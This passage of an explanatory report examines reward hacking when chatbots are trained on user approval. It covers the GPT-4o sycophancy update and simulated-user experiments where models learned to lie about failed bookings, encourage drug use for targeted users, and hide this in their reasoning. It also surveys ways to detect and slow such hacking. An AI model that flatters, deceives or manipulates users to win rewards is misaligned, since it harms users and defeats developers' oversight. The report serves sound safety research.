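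## What happens when users' approval is the reward?

Using real users' reactions as the reward would remove one source of error in a simulated emotion score, because nobody would have to guess how a person feels. But even if a company knew exactly how pleased each user was with each reply, its reward would track the intended objective only as long as the replies that pleased users were also the ones that helped them.

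A reply can affect how a user feels just afterward, whether they come back, and whether they are better off later, and it can help with one of these while hurting another. This invented example shows four replies to the user whose colleagues dismissed an idea.

| Reply | Just afterwards | The next week | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the idea brilliant | delighted | returns for more praise | has presented the same weak proposal again |
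| Gently explains what the colleagues may have objected to | a little stung | stays away, busy reworking the idea | gets a second hearing |
| Says the colleagues will never understand | comforted | returns every evening | avoids the colleagues |
| Listens and lets the user vent | relieved | may or may not return | glad to have talked to someone |

A thumbs-up button records how the user felt just after the reply, and usage statistics record whether they came back. Neither records what happened a month later. These measures don't always conflict with what the user needs, though. A user who only wants to vent, for example, feels better at once and gets what they needed.

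### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had changed the model's system prompt in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

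OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company still considers such ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

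For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 0.5 points ahead. If the ratings make up 30 percent of the total, the candid reply leads by 0.06 points. At 40 percent, the flattering reply leads by 0.02, and GRPO can turn even that small lead into a large advantage.

The company described its explanation as an early assessment. Its posts include no weights or results from training runs with one change removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the ratings. The reward also changed between versions, so the episode looks more like a proxy moving further from the objective than a policy slowly learning to exploit a loophole.

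The update passed most of its tests. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. So the test measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a model that had learned to please people would do well on both.

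Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release felt that this one's behavior was slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI went with the favorable metrics over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the later post, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and consider an additional trial phase for volunteers. It also committed to blocking a release over a model's behavior even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

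### When only a few users reward bad advice

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown in simulation that training on thumbs ratings could lead to manipulation and deception. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad rather than from pairs of replies. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the team then trained it on the conversations with especially positive or negative ratings. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which almost always behaved well before this training.

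There were four settings, and in each the simulated users sometimes rewarded the wrong thing:

- Users who were tempted by something harmful, such as drug use, liked to hear encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users who asked for a booking disliked hearing about an error in the booking tool, which they couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Users who were undecided about a harmful act gave better ratings later if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
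- Users who raised political topics liked agreement, and the model learned to agree with even extreme views.

These habits appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared when the team used Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not every real user would reward a model for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. When only 2 percent of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged those users to take drugs and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

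Suppose 2 percent of users are gameable. An encouraging reply earns +1 from them and −1 from anyone else, and a candid reply earns the reverse. A policy that is candid with everybody averages 0.96, while one that encourages only the gameable users and is candid with the rest averages 1.00. A developer who watches the average would hardly notice the difference, but in conversations with gameable users the two replies differ by 2 points, which gives training a strong signal to encourage those users.

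Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75 percent of the total, barely reduced the harm in conversations about users' temptations, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests. In the other remedy, GPT-4o-mini discarded harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model replaced lying with a subtler exploit that still pleased users. It talked them out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

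When Williams and colleagues asked the trained model to reason before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so its written reasoning didn't reveal the problem either.

The experiment used only simulated users, and its designers wrote the prompts that made those users reward harm. They concede that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic. The results therefore can't show how many real people would reward harmful replies, only that a small minority may be enough for a model to learn to give them.

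In the Tsinghua study of validation-seeking users by Zhang and colleagues, the model took everyone's side more readily, unlike in the 2024 experiment. The results differ because the models had different information about users. Each user's description in the 2024 experiment hinted at their character, while the Tsinghua model had little information to distinguish users unless the researchers gave it the user's goal. When they did, it also largely targeted particular users.

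Commercial chatbots probably fall between these cases. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. Memory gives a policy more information for estimating what a particular user will reward, which could make replies more suitable but could also make targeting easier.

### Rewarding the return visit

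Return visits might seem a better measure of approval than button presses, since returning takes time. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta trained companion characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with engagement as the explicit goal. Over 15 generations of models, the team collected conversations, trained reward models on them, updated the chat model and tested it on users. Seven of the eight versions released between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement in seven-day A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth of engagement and 19.4 percent in depth.

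Nie and colleagues optimized for engagement, but their main reward came from a model trained on annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were, not from users' behavior. They also built models to predict five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user sends another message within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. In the end they used only the predictions for a thumbs-up and for another message, and only to choose which sampled replies to include in supervised training. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

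The ten-minute signal shows why caution makes sense. It counts against a good suggestion if the user with the dismissed idea reads it, closes the app and goes to talk to a colleague, and it counts in favor of a reply so tactless that the user writes back to complain. Using the signal to select replies weakens the pressure to favor the wrong ones but doesn't remove it, because choosing the highest-scoring of several samples is also optimization.

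Meta's team wanted engagement and got it, so the results are not evidence of reward hacking by the usual definition. But a product can meet its designers' objective without benefiting its users, and a seven-day test of engagement cannot show whether users benefited. Nie and colleagues describe the product as centered on entertainment, social connection and well-being, but engagement guided its development.

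Flattery doesn't always bring people back. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users who felt manipulated said they had stopped chatting with AI and kept it only for practical tasks. Many suspected that companies had made the models sycophantic on purpose to keep them engaged. But these accounts come from people who noticed the flattery, and someone who took the praise at face value would have no reason to complain or leave.

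### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Rewarding approval pushes a model toward warmth, among other things, so it matters whether warmth itself has drawbacks. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The training data came from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. Nature published a revised version in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, and the figures here come from that version.

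The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of factual questions. The average increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages. The gap grew when users expressed sadness or a false belief.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | about 7 |
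| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Shorter replies accounted for very little of the gap, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Three models that the team fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as the originals or better.

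The models in this experiment learned by imitating examples in supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward to exploit, so the result is not reward hacking. But it does show a conflict between warmth and accuracy. If warmth by itself makes a model less willing to contradict people, a model trained with reinforcement learning could score higher on even a perfect measure of warmth while giving users worse information.

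Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the cause. They rebuilt the training data as a larger set of 15,870 conversations and added a control that used the original replies with their tone unchanged. The table gives the average change in accuracy over the three factual tests both teams used.

| Model | Original tone, in points | Warm tone, in points |
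|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Training on these conversations hurt accuracy regardless of tone. Shi and colleagues attribute this mainly to a mismatch between chatty, multi-turn training data and short factual questions.

Their control weakens the claim that warmth explains the whole decline, but it doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models held up on the same conversations as the warm ones. The cold replies were newly rewritten and far fewer, which may account for some of the difference. The reply also provides little evidence about sycophancy, because Llama avoided the sycophantic answer in only 3.7 percent of cases before any training, which left almost no room for a decline.

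The two teams' results also differ on emotional messages. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to test questions. This made all six models they tested more honest on one benchmark, but it usually worsened their medical reasoning. The original Llama's medical score fell from 43 to 29 percent, partly because it sometimes referred the user to a crisis service instead of answering the question.

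They also made a preliminary attempt at reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, plus terms for length and quality. Empathy improved, while factual recall and honesty about the model's own beliefs got worse. This is the closest thing to reward hacking in the dispute, but it was a single run of one 7-billion-parameter model.

The most practical result is that a model can learn to vary its tone. Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set in which replies were warm for emotional support, direct for mathematics and firm when a user pressed for agreement. After training on it, Llama avoided the sycophantic answer more than twice as often as before, but still in only 9.6 percent of cases.

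### Telling tact from deference

Developers who want to limit the effects of rewarding approval need a way to measure sycophancy, but some current measures count good manners as sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers took comments that people had written in response to someone's conflict and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite them to sound more open to the other person's view. The verdict on whether the poster was in the wrong stayed the same in 97.9 percent of cases, but scores for social sycophancy rose sharply.

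Zhang and colleagues found the opposite error in the same kind of measure. After training, their models were 6 to 25 percentage points more likely to side with people who were at fault, but a standard validation score hardly rose for any of them and fell for some. The score already counted most warm replies as validating, even those that named the person's fault, so it couldn't detect that the models had stopped naming it.

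A developer who subtracted such a score from the reward would penalize the reply that gently explains the colleagues' objections. The policy could avoid the penalty by being curt, even while telling users what they wanted to hear. A better measure would score the reply's conclusion separately from its kindness.

### What users know about their own needs

The best case for rewarding users' reactions is that no other signal is as direct. The user knows whether the reply misjudged their mood or answered a question they hadn't asked, while an annotator or expert reading the transcript has to guess. People also have a right to decide what they want from a conversation, and a company that overrules them whenever it thinks it knows better will often be wrong. Reactions are also cheap to collect, and they come from the people a product serves rather than from a hired sample.

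The GPT-4o episode supports part of this argument. User feedback helped cause the problem, but it was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognized the problem within two days of release. A company can learn a great deal by reading users' complaints. Using the same feedback as a reward is riskier, because training pushes the policy toward whatever raises the reward, including replies whose flaws the user cannot see. For example, the simulated user whose booking had failed was satisfied because they didn't know it had failed.

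This suggests trusting users more on some questions than on others. They are good judges of whether a reply was cold, confusing or presumptuous, but less able to judge on the spot whether their own idea is brilliant.

OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction would mean asking users later, when they know more, but their later answers are weak evidence about any single reply. Suppose that with a better model, 52 percent of users say a month later that a conversation helped them, up from 50 percent. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 9,800 users for each model. A large company can manage this to compare two models before a release, but it can't reward individual replies that way. Users who have left by then may not answer at all.

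Rewarding satisfaction months later doesn't guarantee safety either. A policy can earn that reward by helping users or by making them more dependent and easier to satisfy. Williams and colleagues cite theoretical work predicting that manipulation will be worst over long horizons. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, harmful behavior did not increase much, but training was too unstable for them to find this reassuring.

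Expert feedback avoids the incentive to please the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, and rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they regard it as an open question whether either approach would preserve both qualities. A joint reward is easiest to build for factual claims, because their accuracy can be checked against known answers. In the example of the dismissed idea, an experienced counselor could see that a reply flatters the user and hides a flaw in the proposal. But the counselor would have to infer from a transcript how much criticism the user could use that evening, and the user's own reaction is better evidence of that.

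## How can reward hacking be caught or slowed during training?

A reward from a judge, a simulated user or a real user will have flaws that nobody has found before training starts. Developers can still estimate which flaw a policy is likely to exploit first and watch for signs that the policy has started exploiting it. They can also try to slow the exploitation in several ways, but none works reliably.

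### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A flaw in a judge can affect training only if the policy writes replies that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a number called exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

The expected number of undeserved rewards per training step is N × p × FPR. N is the number of replies in each step, and p is the share of the starting policy's replies that show a certain pattern. FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly accepts that pattern.

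Suppose a policy writes 256 replies per step. It flatters the user in 4 percent of them, and the judge accepts the flattery 60 percent of the time. It praises its own empathy in another 1 percent, and the judge accepts that 90 percent of the time. Flattery then earns about 6.1 undeserved rewards per step and self-praise about 2.3. The policy should therefore learn to exploit flattery first, even though a test of the judge alone would show self-praise to be the worse flaw.

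Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with a judging model's verdict as the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The policy almost never wrote these by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the team first fine-tuned it on data containing 14 such patterns in different amounts. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one it had seen most often in fine-tuning, but in only 6 was it also the one the judge most often wrongly accepted.

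The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than ordinary data would contain. In six further runs, the team planted only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the data. In every run, exposure again identified which pattern was exploited first, even though one of its two factors always pointed to the other pattern. Exposure also predicted the timing, since doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

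Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a pattern gets exploited at all. It ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the false-positive rate. Predicting exploitation from a judge's low accuracy did worse than chance, at 37.9 percent. In one pair of related judges, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one run.

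The policy exploited judges only on problems it rarely solved. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to these problems, so GRPO gave each accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easier problems, where these judges accepted about two thirds of the answers, the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. In emotional conversation, a reference answer that few honest replies can beat could have the same effect.

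Knowing the most likely exploit doesn't make the judge safe. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern exploited first, the policy exploited another pattern instead. Exploitation began only 10 steps later than in the original for one run and 20 steps later for the other. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit, and in some runs a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

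Exposure is harder to measure for a companion chatbot. A developer can easily count how often the policy praises people, but measuring the false-positive rate requires knowing when the praise was undeserved. The developer could instead count how often the judge prefers the more flattering of two otherwise identical replies, but that rate would include cases where the praise was deserved. The method also covers only patterns that someone has already listed.

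### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Once training is under way, strong judges can grade every checkpoint, but this is expensive. The Scale AI study *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a cheaper check called the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten replies to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then compare the probability that the policy gives each reply with and without the rubric:

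Δ = average of [ℓ(reply | prompt) − ℓ(reply | prompt and rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If a reply has an ℓ of −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. If training starts to teach the policy something else, the gap can widen again.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the reward calculated from the verdicts of a panel of three leading models, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both mostly rise will correlate anyway, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run. With the weak verifier, both peaked partway through training, but the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so a developer who watched only that reward would have had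 no reason to stop.

An error of 100 steps is still large in runs of about 475 steps. The gap also can't reveal a flaw in the rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though the panel preferred the starting model's medical answers when judging without the rubric. A policy that learned to pad its replies because the rubric rewards coverage would still appear to be improving. The method also needs a written rubric, so it doesn't directly apply to a reward such as RLVER's emotion score.

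### Searching the training logs

In their testbed, CHERRL, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for features such as self-praise to an ordinary judge's score. Because they planted each bias, they could estimate when the hacking began. They looked for the first step at which the total reward had diverged from the ordinary judge's score and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring replies. This estimate depends on the thresholds for the two conditions, so they tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

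They then built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools for reading and analyzing training logs. The logs contain prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores, but no information about the planted bias. RHDA compares early replies with late ones, guesses what shortcut the policy has learned, counts how often it appears, and narrows down when it began to spread. The table compares RHDA with a simpler monitor that looks at each training step separately.

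| Planted feature | Task | Estimated onset (range) | RHDA | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Favored words | Instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Format | Instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Favored words | Health | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Phrases of blessing | Health | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |

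RHDA's estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format run, where the onset was unclear. General-purpose coding agents also noticed the hacking in every run, but their estimates were less accurate. Comparing outputs from different training steps probably helped RHDA, because a blessing, like the counseling model's "Okay", is suspicious only once it starts appearing in more responses.

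Accurate timing matters because hacks spread quickly. In all but the format run, the planted behavior became at least 40 percent more common within 100 steps of onset. The policy was also worst at producing the required format on request, succeeding 66 percent of the time compared with 95 to 100 percent for the other features. Flattery is easy to write, so it would probably spread fast.

All six runs contained a hack, so the results don't measure how often RHDA would raise a false alarm. Each run had a single planted bias that could be described in a few words, but a companion chatbot's replies may become warmer and more flattering at the same time. An agent that noticed this change would still have to decide whether it was an improvement. RHDA also doesn't propose a fix.

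### What length, reward and variety can show

Some warning signs, such as sudden changes in response length, take almost no effort to track. A sudden rise would have exposed the reward hacking in the WorldPM run. In the mathematics runs by Lyu and colleagues, length fell instead. When a pattern came to dominate the answers, they became so short that training took 2.7 hours on average instead of 5.5 to 7.

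A jump in reward is a more ambiguous sign of hacking. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the late surge in the gold score probably came from the formula for fooling judges. But reward can also jump because a policy has learned something useful, and a hack that develops gradually causes no jump.

Falling variety can reveal a repeated opening or a stray word such as "galactic", and a program can count both. However, PEER's final diversity score didn't reveal its late repetition, and similarity scores can miss repeated tactics such as giving advice. If a policy praised each user's idea in fresh words, its response length and variety would stay steady, so none of these signs would reveal the flattery.

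### Penalizing drift from the starting model

The usual drift penalty is the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues found to work like stopping training early. Liu and colleagues tried it with the largest of their judges that gave scores without reasoning, using weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked the reward at every weight, much as it did without a penalty. They tested the penalty with only one combination of judge and policy.

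The penalty depends on how much the policy's probabilities change, and a harmful change can add little to it. Raising the share of replies that begin with "Okay" from 1 to 60 percent adds about 2.1 to the KL divergence. A more perceptive reply may require small changes throughout. If it has 100 tokens and each adds 0.05, the total is 5, so the penalty would discourage the better reply more than the bad habit.

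A policy can improve even as it drifts far from its starting model. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write factual biographies. With their own method, accuracy rose as the policy moved away from its starting point. The policy also moved away when trained with a fixed reward model, but without a corresponding gain in accuracy, so distance alone would not have distinguished the two.

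Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report more favorable evidence in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained policies on a standard reward model with and without the penalty. GPT-4 then compared the replies from each with those from the same opponent, a policy trained on the researchers' own reward model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the standard model's policy won, counting ties as half a win.

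| Starting model | Helpfulness: no penalty | Helpfulness: penalty | Harmlessness: no penalty | Harmlessness: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28 | 23 | 22 | 47 |
| Llama3-8B | 40 | 25 | 19 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 | 19 | 20 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 | 26 | 18 | 54 |

On prompts that test whether a model avoids harm, the penalty greatly improved all four policies. On requests for help, it made two worse and two slightly better. One possible reason is that optimizing for harmlessness can make a model overcautious, and staying near the starting model would prevent this. The user with the dismissed idea is asking for help, where the evidence for the penalty is weaker.

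### Stopping early

Early stopping ends training, or returns to an earlier checkpoint, when quality stops improving. It takes little effort and requires no change to the reward. In the Sword Health run, returning to the best checkpoint would have avoided most of the decline in counseling quality.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training reward often gives no signal and a gold judge's scores can be misleading. In the run where a policy learned to fool gpt-oss-120b, a developer who chose the checkpoint with the best gold score would have picked a hacked policy. Stopping at step 500 would probably have avoided the formula, but the developer would have had to read the replies to see why stopping there made sense.

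Stopping at the peak also doesn't remove hacks the policy has already learned. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel rejected many newly credited criteria at the first measurement, long before quality peaked. The best checkpoint is therefore the one where the gains most outweigh the hacks, and it may still flatter users more than the starting model did. Methods that slow the decline after the peak, such as Rubric Dropout, make the exact stopping point less important.

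### A reward model that discards irrelevant detail

The reward model designed by Miao and colleagues, InfoRM, tries to prevent hacking by ignoring features that have nothing to do with people's preferences. It first compresses each reply into a list of numbers and then calculates the reward from that list. Training balances two terms:

objective = log σ(R_w − R_l) − β × (information kept about both replies)

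R_w and R_l are the rewards of the preferred and rejected replies, and σ turns their difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The first term favors predicting the human choice, and the second penalizes keeping information, so a detail is worth keeping only if it helps predict that choice.

The team then found that hacked replies were outliers in the compressed space. They measure how unusual a reply is by its Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's replies, which accounts for how much those replies normally vary in each direction. For example, if two features are unrelated, a reply that is 3 standard deviations from the average on one and 4 on the other has a distance of 5. Subtracting a multiple of this distance from the reward discourages outliers. The share of replies that are outliers can also serve as a warning sign. At the suggested threshold, about 1 percent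 of normal replies would count as outliers by chance.

With Llama2-7B, the policy trained with InfoRM won 58.5 percent of helpfulness comparisons against the policy trained with the standard reward model and lost 13.9 percent. Adding the distance penalty helped less, winning 28.2 percent of comparisons against InfoRM alone and losing 24.2 percent. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. It also identified the hacked replies using a list of common hacks, so the finding that hacks are outliers applies best to hacks researchers already know.

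Compression can remove only details that do not help predict the labels. In the Echo-N1 data, longer replies usually won, so InfoRM would probably have kept length as a useful predictor. It would probably keep flattery too if raters like it. The distance penalty could also miss flattery, because a flattering reply may look much like the starting model's ordinary warmth, and it could penalize an unusually perceptive reply as an outlier.

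### Retraining the judge

When a policy fools a judge, adding the misleading replies to the judge's training data with the correct label can fix the known exploit but leave others open, as in the study of meaningless tokens that Gupta and Joshi cite. Changing the judge's instructions has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues wrote rules against misleading text they had seen in early experiments, but their policies still found a new way to fool the judges.

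RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic) makes this contest continuous. The policy writes an answer, and a second model, the critic, names one likely error in it. An outside validator then checks whether the error is real. If it is, the critic gets 1 point and the policy gets 0; otherwise the scores are reversed. Both models keep learning, so the critic can adapt when the policy's behavior changes.

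In the biography experiment, the validator checked claims against Wikipedia. When Qwen3-8B wrote eight sentences about each person, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3 to 88.9 percent, using 76,800 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent but needed 438,949 checks. Training on a fixed reward model reached only 72.3 percent.

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These tests used the smaller Qwen3-4B.

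| Version | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Full RLAC | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Critic stops learning | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Validator gives random answers | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

The frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, but only because the policy wrote fewer facts, both correct and incorrect. The policy had learned to avoid the errors that this critic checked for. In a similar experiment on code, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent over three rounds, while an adapting critic's share stayed above 39 percent.

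A reliable validator was essential. When random answers replaced the validator's, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training. Wikipedia can't show whether the praise in a comforting reply was unearned, and using another language model as the validator would bring back the original problem, because the critic could earn points for accusations that merely sound convincing.

The method might still work for narrower accusations. A validator could check whether a reply invented a detail about the meeting, ignored a direct question or repeated advice the user had already rejected. People could also act as validators. At 30 seconds per check, the 76,800 checks in the biography experiment would take 640 hours, which a company could afford to pay for. But people would often disagree about whether praise was earned, and a critic could learn which accusations they tend to accept.

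### What researchers have tried on emotional conversation

The experiments on exposure, the self-internalization gap, RHDA, InfoRM and RLAC used other tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and biographies. Liu and colleagues tested the drift penalty on general instructions. These methods may behave differently when nobody can confidently tell which replies are hacks.

In emotional conversation, the Echo-N1 team rebuilt its human-likeness judge after the policy began to ignore users' messages, though it used the saved hacked outputs only for testing. PEER's penalty for similar replies and the reward for varying supportive tactics also target habits seen in emotional conversation. At Sword Health, a language model listed the counseling policy's bad habits during training, much as RHDA searches for repeated shortcuts.

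A developer could also apply CHERRL's design to a companion chatbot by adding a small bonus for calling users' ideas brilliant, training a policy on the combined reward, and seeing which warning signs appear before the flattery becomes common. This would show whether the monitoring can catch at least one hack that resembles kindness, though it would not reveal the judge's own biases.
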